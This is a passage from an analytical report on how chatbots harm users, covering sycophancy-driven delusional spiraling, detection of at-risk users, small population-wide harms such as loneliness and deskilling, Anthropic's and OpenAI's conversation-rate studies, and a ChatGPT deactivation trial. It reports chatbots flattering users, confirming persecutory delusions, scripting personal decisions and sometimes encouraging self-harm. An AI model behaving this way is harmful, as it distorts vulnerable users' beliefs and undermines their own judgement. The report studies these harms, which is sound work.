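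The view also risks becoming circular. When someone with no previous diagnosis becomes delusional, clinicians often say the person may have had a hidden risk factor. They may be right, but if the breakdown itself counts as proof of vulnerability, no case could be evidence against the view. A fair test would have to measure people's risk before they became heavy users.

Even careful reasoning may not be enough to protect someone. Suppose a woman gives her new theory of physics a 5% chance of being right and believes her chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, each independent endorsement doubles her odds. They start at 1 to 19, so the probability she gives her theory rises to about 63% after five endorsements and about 93% after eight. Her reasoning is sound, but if the chatbot endorses every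 theory, its endorsements aren't evidence and she should still give hers a 5% chance.

She could avoid this mistake by learning that the chatbot flatters people. But Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a more detailed model in which even an ideally rational user can become dangerously confident in a false belief. The effect persisted when they told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and when they prevented the chatbot from making false claims. Accuracy alone might not help because a chatbot can mislead someone by mentioning only the true facts that support their idea. The model shows that a user can spiral without any defect in their reasoning, but not that this is common, so it counts against Torous's strict version of the view more than against the claim that severe cases are rare.

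### Can companies find the people at risk?

Targeted protection also depends on recognising who needs it. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on 28 patients at one American medical centre whose clinicians linked their psychosis to chatbot use. Of these patients, 61% were in their first episode. Many such people would have had no diagnosis to disclose. They may also be hard to identify from their conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when simulated users expressed them subtly.

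Repeated use can do harm even when each conversation looks fine. Sarma describes a patient with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day and gets a sensible, reassuring answer each time. The repetition may make her anxiety worse, but a filter that checks one answer at a time would not detect the problem.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and a detector finds 90% of these users but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 who are at risk and 9,990 who are not, so about eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if the chatbot only asks an extra question, but not if it locks people out or calls the police. Collecting more information about users' mental health to reduce these errors would also create a privacy problem.

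### Foreseeable users and the cost to everyone else

A company that offers a product to everyone can expect some of its users to be ill, grieving or very young, even if it can't tell which ones. Product safety rules often work on this basis. For example, American law has required child-resistant caps on many medicines since the 1970s, including medicines for adults who live alone. By this argument, developers should make the ordinary version of a chatbot safe for the vulnerable people they can expect to use it, rather than rely on identifying those people first. Au Yeung, who helped develop a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that developers, not users, are responsible for safeguards.

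Defenders of targeted protection reply that broad restrictions would burden the many people who benefit. Dohnány and colleagues expect many users to gain from low-level psychological support and help with personal problems, and they want monitoring that does not hold back a useful technology. A one-hour daily limit, for example, would interrupt a programmer at work and a disabled man who uses an assistant to write his letters. It could also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, such as a woman with schizophrenia who uses an assistant to understand a benefits form.

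This is a good argument against time limits and blanket refusals, but a weak one against changes that barely inconvenience ordinary users. Making a chatbot less sycophantic would probably give most users better answers, and it would also protect people whom no detector had flagged. Dohnány and colleagues expect the most vulnerable people to face the greatest risk, but they think the same feedback loop probably affects the wider population in subtler ways, which safeguards designed to detect a crisis would miss.

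## The view that ordinary use does a little harm to very many people

Some researchers think the main harm from chatbots comes from normal use by healthy people. For example, a man might ask an assistant how to word a complaint instead of asking a colleague, or a student might have it solve the last problems on her worksheet. Nothing goes wrong in either conversation. But if millions of people do this every day for years, they may end up lonelier and less capable than they would otherwise have been.

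Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compare users to a frog in slowly heating water, since each use seems harmless until the total effect is hard to reverse. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, think AI developers and researchers overlook such risks partly because the risks are hard to see in any single conversation. Their keyword search of papers from leading AI conferences found that only 10 of about 18,000 from 2025 concerned users' thinking or mental health. None was about deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to machines. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but probably not enough to show that these topics are widely studied.

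### How ordinary use could do harm

Chatbots may displace contact with other people even when nobody uses them for company. Zhao and colleagues found in a deactivation experiment that regular users became slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI. They argue that everyday tasks give people reasons to talk. A woman who rings her father to ask how long to roast a chicken also hears about his bad knee. If she asks an assistant, she gets the cooking time sooner and doesn't ring. Using a chatbot also spares people from admitting ignorance to someone, taking up their time and perhaps owing them a favour.

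In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), Chow, Deng and colleagues asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI, then rate how willing they would be to seek a colleague's help. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI lowered their ratings by an average of 0.24 points. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for looking up facts or seeking reassurance about their work. Workers were more willing to seek help if their colleagues could see what they had asked the AI. The ratings measure intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently with real colleagues.

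Users can also delegate judgements that depend on their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to protect a local forest but has little time, so they have an assistant draft a public comment on plans to clear it. If the draft misstates their position, they have acted against their own values, although they could have written a faithful comment themselves. One such comment hardly matters, but Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects compound, because people who act on an assistant's judgements end up in situations that reflect those judgements. A man who lets an assistant decide which friends to forgive and which jobs to take might, after ten years, be living a life he would not have chosen. This is plausible, but they analysed conversations one at a time, so their data cannot show whether it happens.

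People need practice to learn a skill and to keep it, so Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect that those who hand a task over entirely will fail to learn it or gradually forget it. Liu and colleagues found that after a short session with an assistant, people solved fewer problems alone than people who had never had one. They think that willingness to make an effort may suffer too. Once an assistant has solved a problem in seconds, ten minutes on the next one seems long, so the user asks again and becomes even less patient. She also misses the chance to find out that she could have solved it herself.

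### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known argument that effects like these can matter even if each is too small to notice. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method.

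Parfit argues that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice. If it could not, the pain after one turn would be no worse than before it, the pain after two turns no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand. Severe pain would then be no worse than mild pain, which is absurd. Anyone who rejects Parfit's conclusion has to say that "no worse than" does not carry over from step to step, and must then accept that acts can together make a person much worse off even though no single act makes the person any worse off.

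Parfit was less sure how to explain why the torturers act wrongly. One explanation is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which is a large total. Another is that each belongs to a group that together causes terrible suffering. In 1984 he preferred the second explanation because it was less controversial. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he withdrew the claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the group. If his later view is right, a developer who makes a hundred million users slightly worse off is responsible for the total harm, whatever other developers do.

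In Parfit's example, the old method resembles one person's use of a chatbot, where each of a thousand conversations might weaken a skill imperceptibly. The new method resembles a developer's decision about how an assistant behaves, which affects every user a little. But under both methods the victims end up in severe pain, because the tiny effects add up in each of them. If years of ordinary use leave each user only slightly lonelier, nobody suffers severely, and the example does not show that the total harm is terrible.

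That conclusion requires adding up slight harms to different people, which many philosophers resist. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching. His example suggests that slight harms to many people cannot outweigh a grave harm to one, but it gives no reason to ignore slight harms when preventing them would only make an assistant slightly less convenient.

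### A small shift across a large population

A slight effect on everyone can also produce severe outcomes in some people, in which case the argument doesn't depend on adding up trivial harms. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that many people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used for Down's syndrome, the risk per 1,000 births was 0.7 for mothers under 30 and 13.1 for those aged 40 to 44, and it was higher still for older mothers. But women under 30 had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome because they had 78% of all births, while women of 40 and over had 13% of the babies with the condition.

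The same can happen when an average moves slightly. Suppose that loneliness scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that a person counts as severely lonely if their score is more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average. That describes 2.28% of people. If chatbots raised everyone's score by 0.1 SD, the threshold would be only 1.9 SD above the new average, and 2.87% of people would be beyond it. In a population of 100 million, about 600,000 more people would count as severely lonely. By comparison, if one user in 1,000 were vulnerable and a tenth of those came to serious harm, there would be 10,000 cases per 100 million users.

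The comparison makes the view look slightly stronger than it is. The 600,000 people were already just below the threshold, and chatbots made each of them only 0.1 SD lonelier. That is serious if something important happens near the threshold, such as people giving up work, but much less so if researchers chose the threshold for convenience. The calculation also assumes that everyone's score rises equally. If only people with plenty of friends became lonelier, hardly anyone would cross the threshold, but if the rise were mainly among people who were already lonely, the number could exceed 600,000.

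Stephen John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* contrasts "high-risk strategies", which protect the few people in most danger, with "population strategies", such as a minimum price for alcohol, which slightly reduce the risk for everyone. Detecting users in crisis is a high-risk strategy, while having an assistant offer a hint before it solves a homework problem would be a population strategy. Rose warned that when each person gains so little, even a small side effect can cancel the benefit. A billion people might have to put up with a less convenient assistant for an improvement that few of them would notice.

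### Fading effects, benefits and accepted costs

Small effects add up only if they last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, so they do not know whether the impairment would have lasted for hours or days. If it wears off by the evening, it might not accumulate over a year of daily use. People may also adapt. For example, two coworkers who no longer ask each other about spreadsheets might start having lunch together.

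Small benefits add up too. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint adds only a thousandth of a pint to each man's share, but everyone should clearly contribute. By the same reasoning, an assistant that saved a billion people five minutes a day would free up about 83 million hours a day. A worker who has fewer chats with colleagues but gets home earlier to her children may be no worse off overall, in which case the assistant has not harmed her. Her colleagues may also welcome fewer interruptions. Proponents can reply that people will tend to overrate chatbots because the benefits are immediate and obvious while the harms come later. That is a good reason to distrust users' impressions, but it does not show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

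People may accept other harms knowingly. Many people who rely on calculators and satellite navigation know they have become worse at mental arithmetic and finding their way, and do not mind. The worry that tools weaken people's abilities is also old. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, recalls that in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates warned that writing would weaken people's memories. Socrates may have been right, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get a better memory.

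The comparison with calculators has limits. According to *AI as Part of Self* (2026), earlier tools supported separate mental tasks, whereas generative AI explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. A person may gradually stop forming her own opinion of the news without noticing, though she would know if she had given up long division. Some users also have little choice about using AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes workplaces that encourage staff to use it as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work.

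Accepting harm to oneself does not settle the matter if other people are harmed too. Parfit describes commuters who each save time by driving instead of taking the bus, but slow everyone else down. When most of them drive, they all arrive late. Assistants could displace conversation at work in the same way. Each employee saves ten minutes by asking an assistant, and each time a colleague loses a conversation. Although each choice is sensible, the office could become lonelier than any of them wanted.

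### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill does not always disempower people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those judgements.

Ferdman similarly thinks that people can lose skills such as hunting, basket-weaving or even coding without being worse off, but that it is always bad to lose the core capacities to know, create, form relationships and persevere, because a good human life consists partly in exercising them. Reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter, for example, lacks the value of climbing it. This argument will not persuade people who think a good life is simply a pleasant one.

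Even if Ferdman is right about what matters, ordinary use may not damage it. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Brain-training exercises usually improve performance on the trained task without improving these abilities in general. This suggests the abilities are hard to change and might also survive disuse. Cash and colleagues leave open whether decades of reliance on AI, or reliance from early childhood, could still weaken them.

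Writing is harder to classify than navigation. A woman who can no longer compose a difficult letter by herself has lost little if she can still tell whether an assistant's draft says what she means. But if she used to work out what she meant by writing, she may also have lost some judgement. Skills also matter when people need them to catch the machine's mistakes. A driver notices when satellite navigation sends him towards a river, but a tenant who has stopped reading contracts is unlikely to notice that a summary has left out a clause.

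### The evidence the view needs

To support this view, researchers need to show that chatbots cause lasting harm to ordinary users. Surveys link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they do not establish that anyone's skills declined. People who dislike analysis may simply use AI more. A convincing trial would randomly assign ordinary users to groups, follow them for months and measure benefits as well as harms. It would also have to be large, because a simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

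Such trials may become harder to run as chatbots spread. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. If nearly everyone uses chatbots, comparisons among users could identify the vulnerable few but miss an effect on everybody. Researchers can still pay users to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a break of a few weeks may not restore skills lost over years and cannot restore skills that users never learned.

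## How often conversations go wrong

Trials that follow ordinary users for months are expensive, but the companies that run chatbots already hold records of millions of conversations and can search them for signs of trouble. In one such search, Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values.

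### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distortion. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister about their mother's care. If an assistant tells her that her sister obviously wants the house, she may come to believe something false (reality distortion). If she asks who is in the wrong and adopts the assistant's verdict, her judgement may not reflect her own values (value judgement distortion). If the assistant writes a message breaking off contact and she sends it unchanged, she may do something she doesn't really want to do (action distortion). The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of their study.

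| Potential for | Mild example | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant fails to correct a mistaken statistic | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
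| Action distortion | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those with little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

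In one group of severe cases, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. It used phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches as evidence. For other users, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it was usually by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it rarely made things up outright. Users generally asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and seldom objected to them.

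Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Opus 4.5 detected actual reality distortion in 0.048% and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no actual value judgement distortion. It also checked conversations with moderate potential, so the 0.048% may include conversations outside the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

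The subject made a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% for health or for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide for someone who mostly discusses their marriage.

Opus 4.5 also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely. It found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe emotional attachment to Claude (about 1 in 1,200), severe dependence (1 in 2,500) and treating Claude as an absolute authority (1 in 3,900) were rarer. Disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of each circumstance. That doesn't show vulnerability made Claude's answers worse, because people in a crisis also ask different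 questions.

### How reliable the ratings are

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one step. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". They also found that the initial screening kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

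False alarms could also inflate such low rates. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The published rates have narrow margins of error, but these cover only sampling error, not wrong ratings. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not give high-precision estimates. The rough estimate that severe cases are somewhere around one in a thousand is much more reliable than the exact figure.

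Opus 4.5 also could not check many of the beliefs it rated. Reality distortion potential most often involved beliefs about what other people think or feel. When Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulating her, a rater can see that Claude is too confident for a claim based on only her account, but can't tell whether the claim is wrong.

The descriptions of typical cases deserve more caution than the rates. An Anthropic tool then known as Clio produced them by having a model summarise groups of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such descriptions tend to exaggerate, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends counting conversations in fixed categories instead, as Sharma and colleagues did for their main rates.

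The results may not hold for other assistants, which have different users and answer the same question differently. They may not hold for Claude today either, because Anthropic has released several new models since December 2025.

### Higher approval and rising rates

Users of Claude can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of potential and across topics.

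This fits what is known about sycophancy, but it doesn't show that users prefer to give up their judgement. Few people rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs. It was above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. A company that relied on ratings alone would therefore miss some of the most important cases.

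Another experiment tested whether Anthropic's own training would reward disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. This suggests that the preference model did little to cause or correct the problem.

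Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models cannot be the whole explanation. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have stopped sending ratings to complain about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and the trend in rated conversations may differ from that in all conversations.

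### From conversations to users

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential and over 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users. Both figures count conversations rather than people harmed, since one user may have several such conversations and come to no harm in any of them.

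Someone who has 500 conversations a year would have 0.38 severe ones on average. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one severe conversation in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰, or about 32%.

That assumption cannot be right. Severe vulnerability appears in 1 conversation in 300, so the assumption would imply that 81% of such users have at least one conversation a year while in something like an acute crisis. It is far more likely that some people are in crisis for weeks and talk to Claude about it repeatedly. Reality distortion is probably concentrated in certain users too, since a man who believes his colleagues are spying on him will return to the subject.

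If every user had 500 conversations a year, the same average of 0.38 severe conversations per user could mean very different risks. As many as 38% of users could have a severe conversation, if nobody had more than one, or as few as 0.076%, if every conversation those users had was severe. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations one at a time, so their data cannot narrow this range. The 32% figure is close to the upper limit, and the true share is probably a good deal lower.

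Habits also change with experience. *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users. A single average rate therefore doesn't describe either group exactly.

Another drawback of counting conversations is that they vary greatly in length. Many of the severe cases ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, while a question about a recipe may take two. Severe cases would probably make up a larger share of messages, or of the time people spend with Claude, than of conversations.

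### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published rates per user as well as per message. The figures in the table come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), except for the last column, which is the weekly rate multiplied by the roughly 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
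|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up. At the same rates, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. But ChatGPT and its users have changed since OpenAI estimated those rates.

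The share of people affected over a year can't be calculated from a weekly rate alone. It must be between 0.07%, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6%, if different people did each week. OpenAI has not said where in this range it falls.

The table describes the condition of users, not the quality of ChatGPT's answers. It counts a conversation in which ChatGPT persuades a suicidal man to ring a crisis line the same way as one in which it encourages him to kill himself. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal even without a chatbot. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory answers by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it did not give the rate in ordinary use before the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many remained. The clinicians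 who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI stressed that small changes in measurement could greatly alter such low rates, and that it accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It has since said that the estimates may change significantly. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an April investigation by The Observer, still used the October figures. It reports that members of OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being did not know how the company reached its figure for psychosis and mania. Until OpenAI publishes its definitions and error rates, the table is best read as a rough guide to how many people bring serious problems to ChatGPT.

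### Personal guidance and consequential tasks

Warning signs are much more common when the threshold is lower and the sample contains only personal questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 38,000 conversations in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of the conversations, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy included agreeing, based only on the user's account, that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, and telling a user that quitting a job without a plan was the right decision.

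Guidance made up about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance appeared in roughly 0.5%, or 1 in 185. That is about seven times the rate of severe reality distortion potential, mainly because a flattering answer is a far milder failing than confirming a delusion. Relationship questions produced about a third of the sycophantic conversations but made up an eighth of guidance conversations.

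Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users objected and in 9% of the others. Anthropic used these patterns in training, and Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic measured this by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, which is a harder test than ordinary use. It does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because other parts of the training changed too.

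Outside researchers have begun to study the same kind of records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three groups each chose their own questions and received only aggregated results. An Oxford laboratory studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time programmers save. Both had only preliminary results then. A Stanford group studied how much is at stake in the tasks people delegate.

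*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results for 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers rated tasks by whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. They rated 44% of tasks as consequential, for example because they affected other people or were hard to undo, and another 12% as high-stakes, such as irreversible legal or financial work. Since 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, about 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, including about 8% with high-stakes tasks. Anthropic's announcement says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but that figure leaves out the conversations with no task to rate.

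These figures suggest that people use assistants for important tasks as well as trivial ones. They don't measure how often the answers were wrong, since a contract summary counts as high-stakes whether or not it is accurate. Users seemed to take more care when more depended on the result. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the least important tasks but 13% of the high-stakes ones, and high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long. In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted. That is somewhat reassuring, but a user can thoroughly rewrite a contract clause and still not notice that it is legally void.

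Shao and colleagues found that 49.7% of conversations go wrong in a much weaker sense, with some friction such as a misunderstood request. Users tried to fix the problem in most of these cases, and often ended up with a clearer request or a better result. A high rate of friction may be a good sign, because people who never object to answers may not be reading them closely.

The Stanford researchers checked their model's ratings only lightly, comparing its labels with their own on ten public conversations for each question. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until all the labels matched on the conversations they had sampled. Instructions adjusted to fit ten examples may work much less well on other conversations. All these studies of Claude also depend on data that Anthropic chose to provide. MIT Media Lab's *We still don’t know how people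 are really using AI* describes an independent collection of 24,521 conversations, from seven earlier datasets, that researchers could use to check companies' findings. It is large enough to study common uses, but at a rate of 0.076% it would contain only about 19 severe cases.

### What conversation records leave out

Even perfect ratings would measure only the risk of harm. Suppose Claude tells a woman that her boyfriend's messages are controlling, and she leaves him. The transcript doesn't show whether he was controlling, how she fared afterwards, or whether her friends had already told her the same thing. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, while some said they used AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead.

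Records of single conversations are even less informative about harm that builds up over time. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a conversation gets the lowest rating for action distortion when the assistant helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks. A student could have an assistant solve 300 homework problems and learn almost nothing, and every conversation would get that rating. Their study is therefore mostly evidence about whether serious harm falls on a few people, and it provides almost none about whether ordinary use slowly weakens skills or friendships.

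### Why incident counts have no denominator

Databases of AI incidents collect harms that somebody has reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reports depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use the technology, and how often each use does harm. If reports double in a year, chatbots may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or newspapers may have become more interested. Databases built from news stories also over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries, such as suicides, and miss gradual harms, such as a slow loss of confidence.

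A single entry can also stand for one person or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching reports from 2024 and 12 from 2025, but estimated that the 2025 reports represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from two general reports, one of which was about OpenAI's own estimates. In another database, run by the OECD, they found 77 reports from 2025, but only three individual incidents remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

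They then estimated the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm by applying OpenAI's 0.15% to estimated numbers of American chatbot users. The total rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They put the number with a bad response at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of conversations that went wrong rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. A headline about rising harm and a company's claim that its product had become safer would both have been accurate.

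The totals are probably much too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI had chosen difficult cases for those tests and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. They also assumed that 0.15% held for every chatbot in both years. Their model gave only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use was growing while each use became less harmful.

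Lists of known cases are even harder to turn into a rate. The Observer identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases that alleged death or serious psychiatric harm, and a support group, The Human Line, had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies. Dividing 376 by a billion users would give a tiny but meaningless figure, because most people who have such an emergency will never hear of the group. The 376 cases also don't set a firm minimum for the number of people chatbots have harmed, since some of the people counted might have fallen ill anyway.

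## What weeks and months of use do to the ordinary user

An experiment can estimate how users would have fared on average without a chatbot, which conversation records can't show. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this with a deactivation experiment in the United States between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

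### Two weeks without AI

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That difference would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Few people would notice such a change, but across a population it could bring many people below a threshold for severe loneliness. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

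People who went without AI also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported (by 0.10 SD). In short daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the control group, and the difference grew over the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that people who gave up AI worked fewer hours to make time to socialize.

The extra socializing probably explains part of the fall in loneliness. Time spent socializing and satisfaction with it, both measured after one week, statistically accounted for some of the difference in loneliness between the groups at the end. But nobody assigned people to socialize, and feeling less lonely may also make people more likely to go out.

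Giving up AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of well-being. The nuisance of doing without a useful tool may have offset small social gains, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so they could easily have missed an improvement in mood as small as the fall in loneliness.

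The average also combines very different experiences. When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or worse experience.

Two weeks after the trial ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. It also felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 SD each), although neither difference had been clear at the end of the trial. The effect on loneliness may not have grown after the break, because the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 SD is well within the margin of error and only 442 people answered the later survey. The two-week group also reported still using AI less than the control group, so the break may not have ended for some people. Account data from the 326 people who shared them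 did not clearly confirm this lower use.

When people gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the number of minutes a day they had used it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes part of people's routines. A man who has asked ChatGPT about every recipe and leaking tap for three years would have replaced more phone calls with it than someone who signed up last month, even if the newcomer chats for longer each evening.

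This is the trial's most interesting result for anyone worried about slow harm, but also one of the least secure. The trial didn't randomly assign when people signed up, and early users may differ from later ones in age, work or temperament. The comparison of daily time also can't show whether regular users lose more than people who open ChatGPT twice a month, because everyone in the trial used it for at least 15 minutes a day.

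### Who took part and who dropped out

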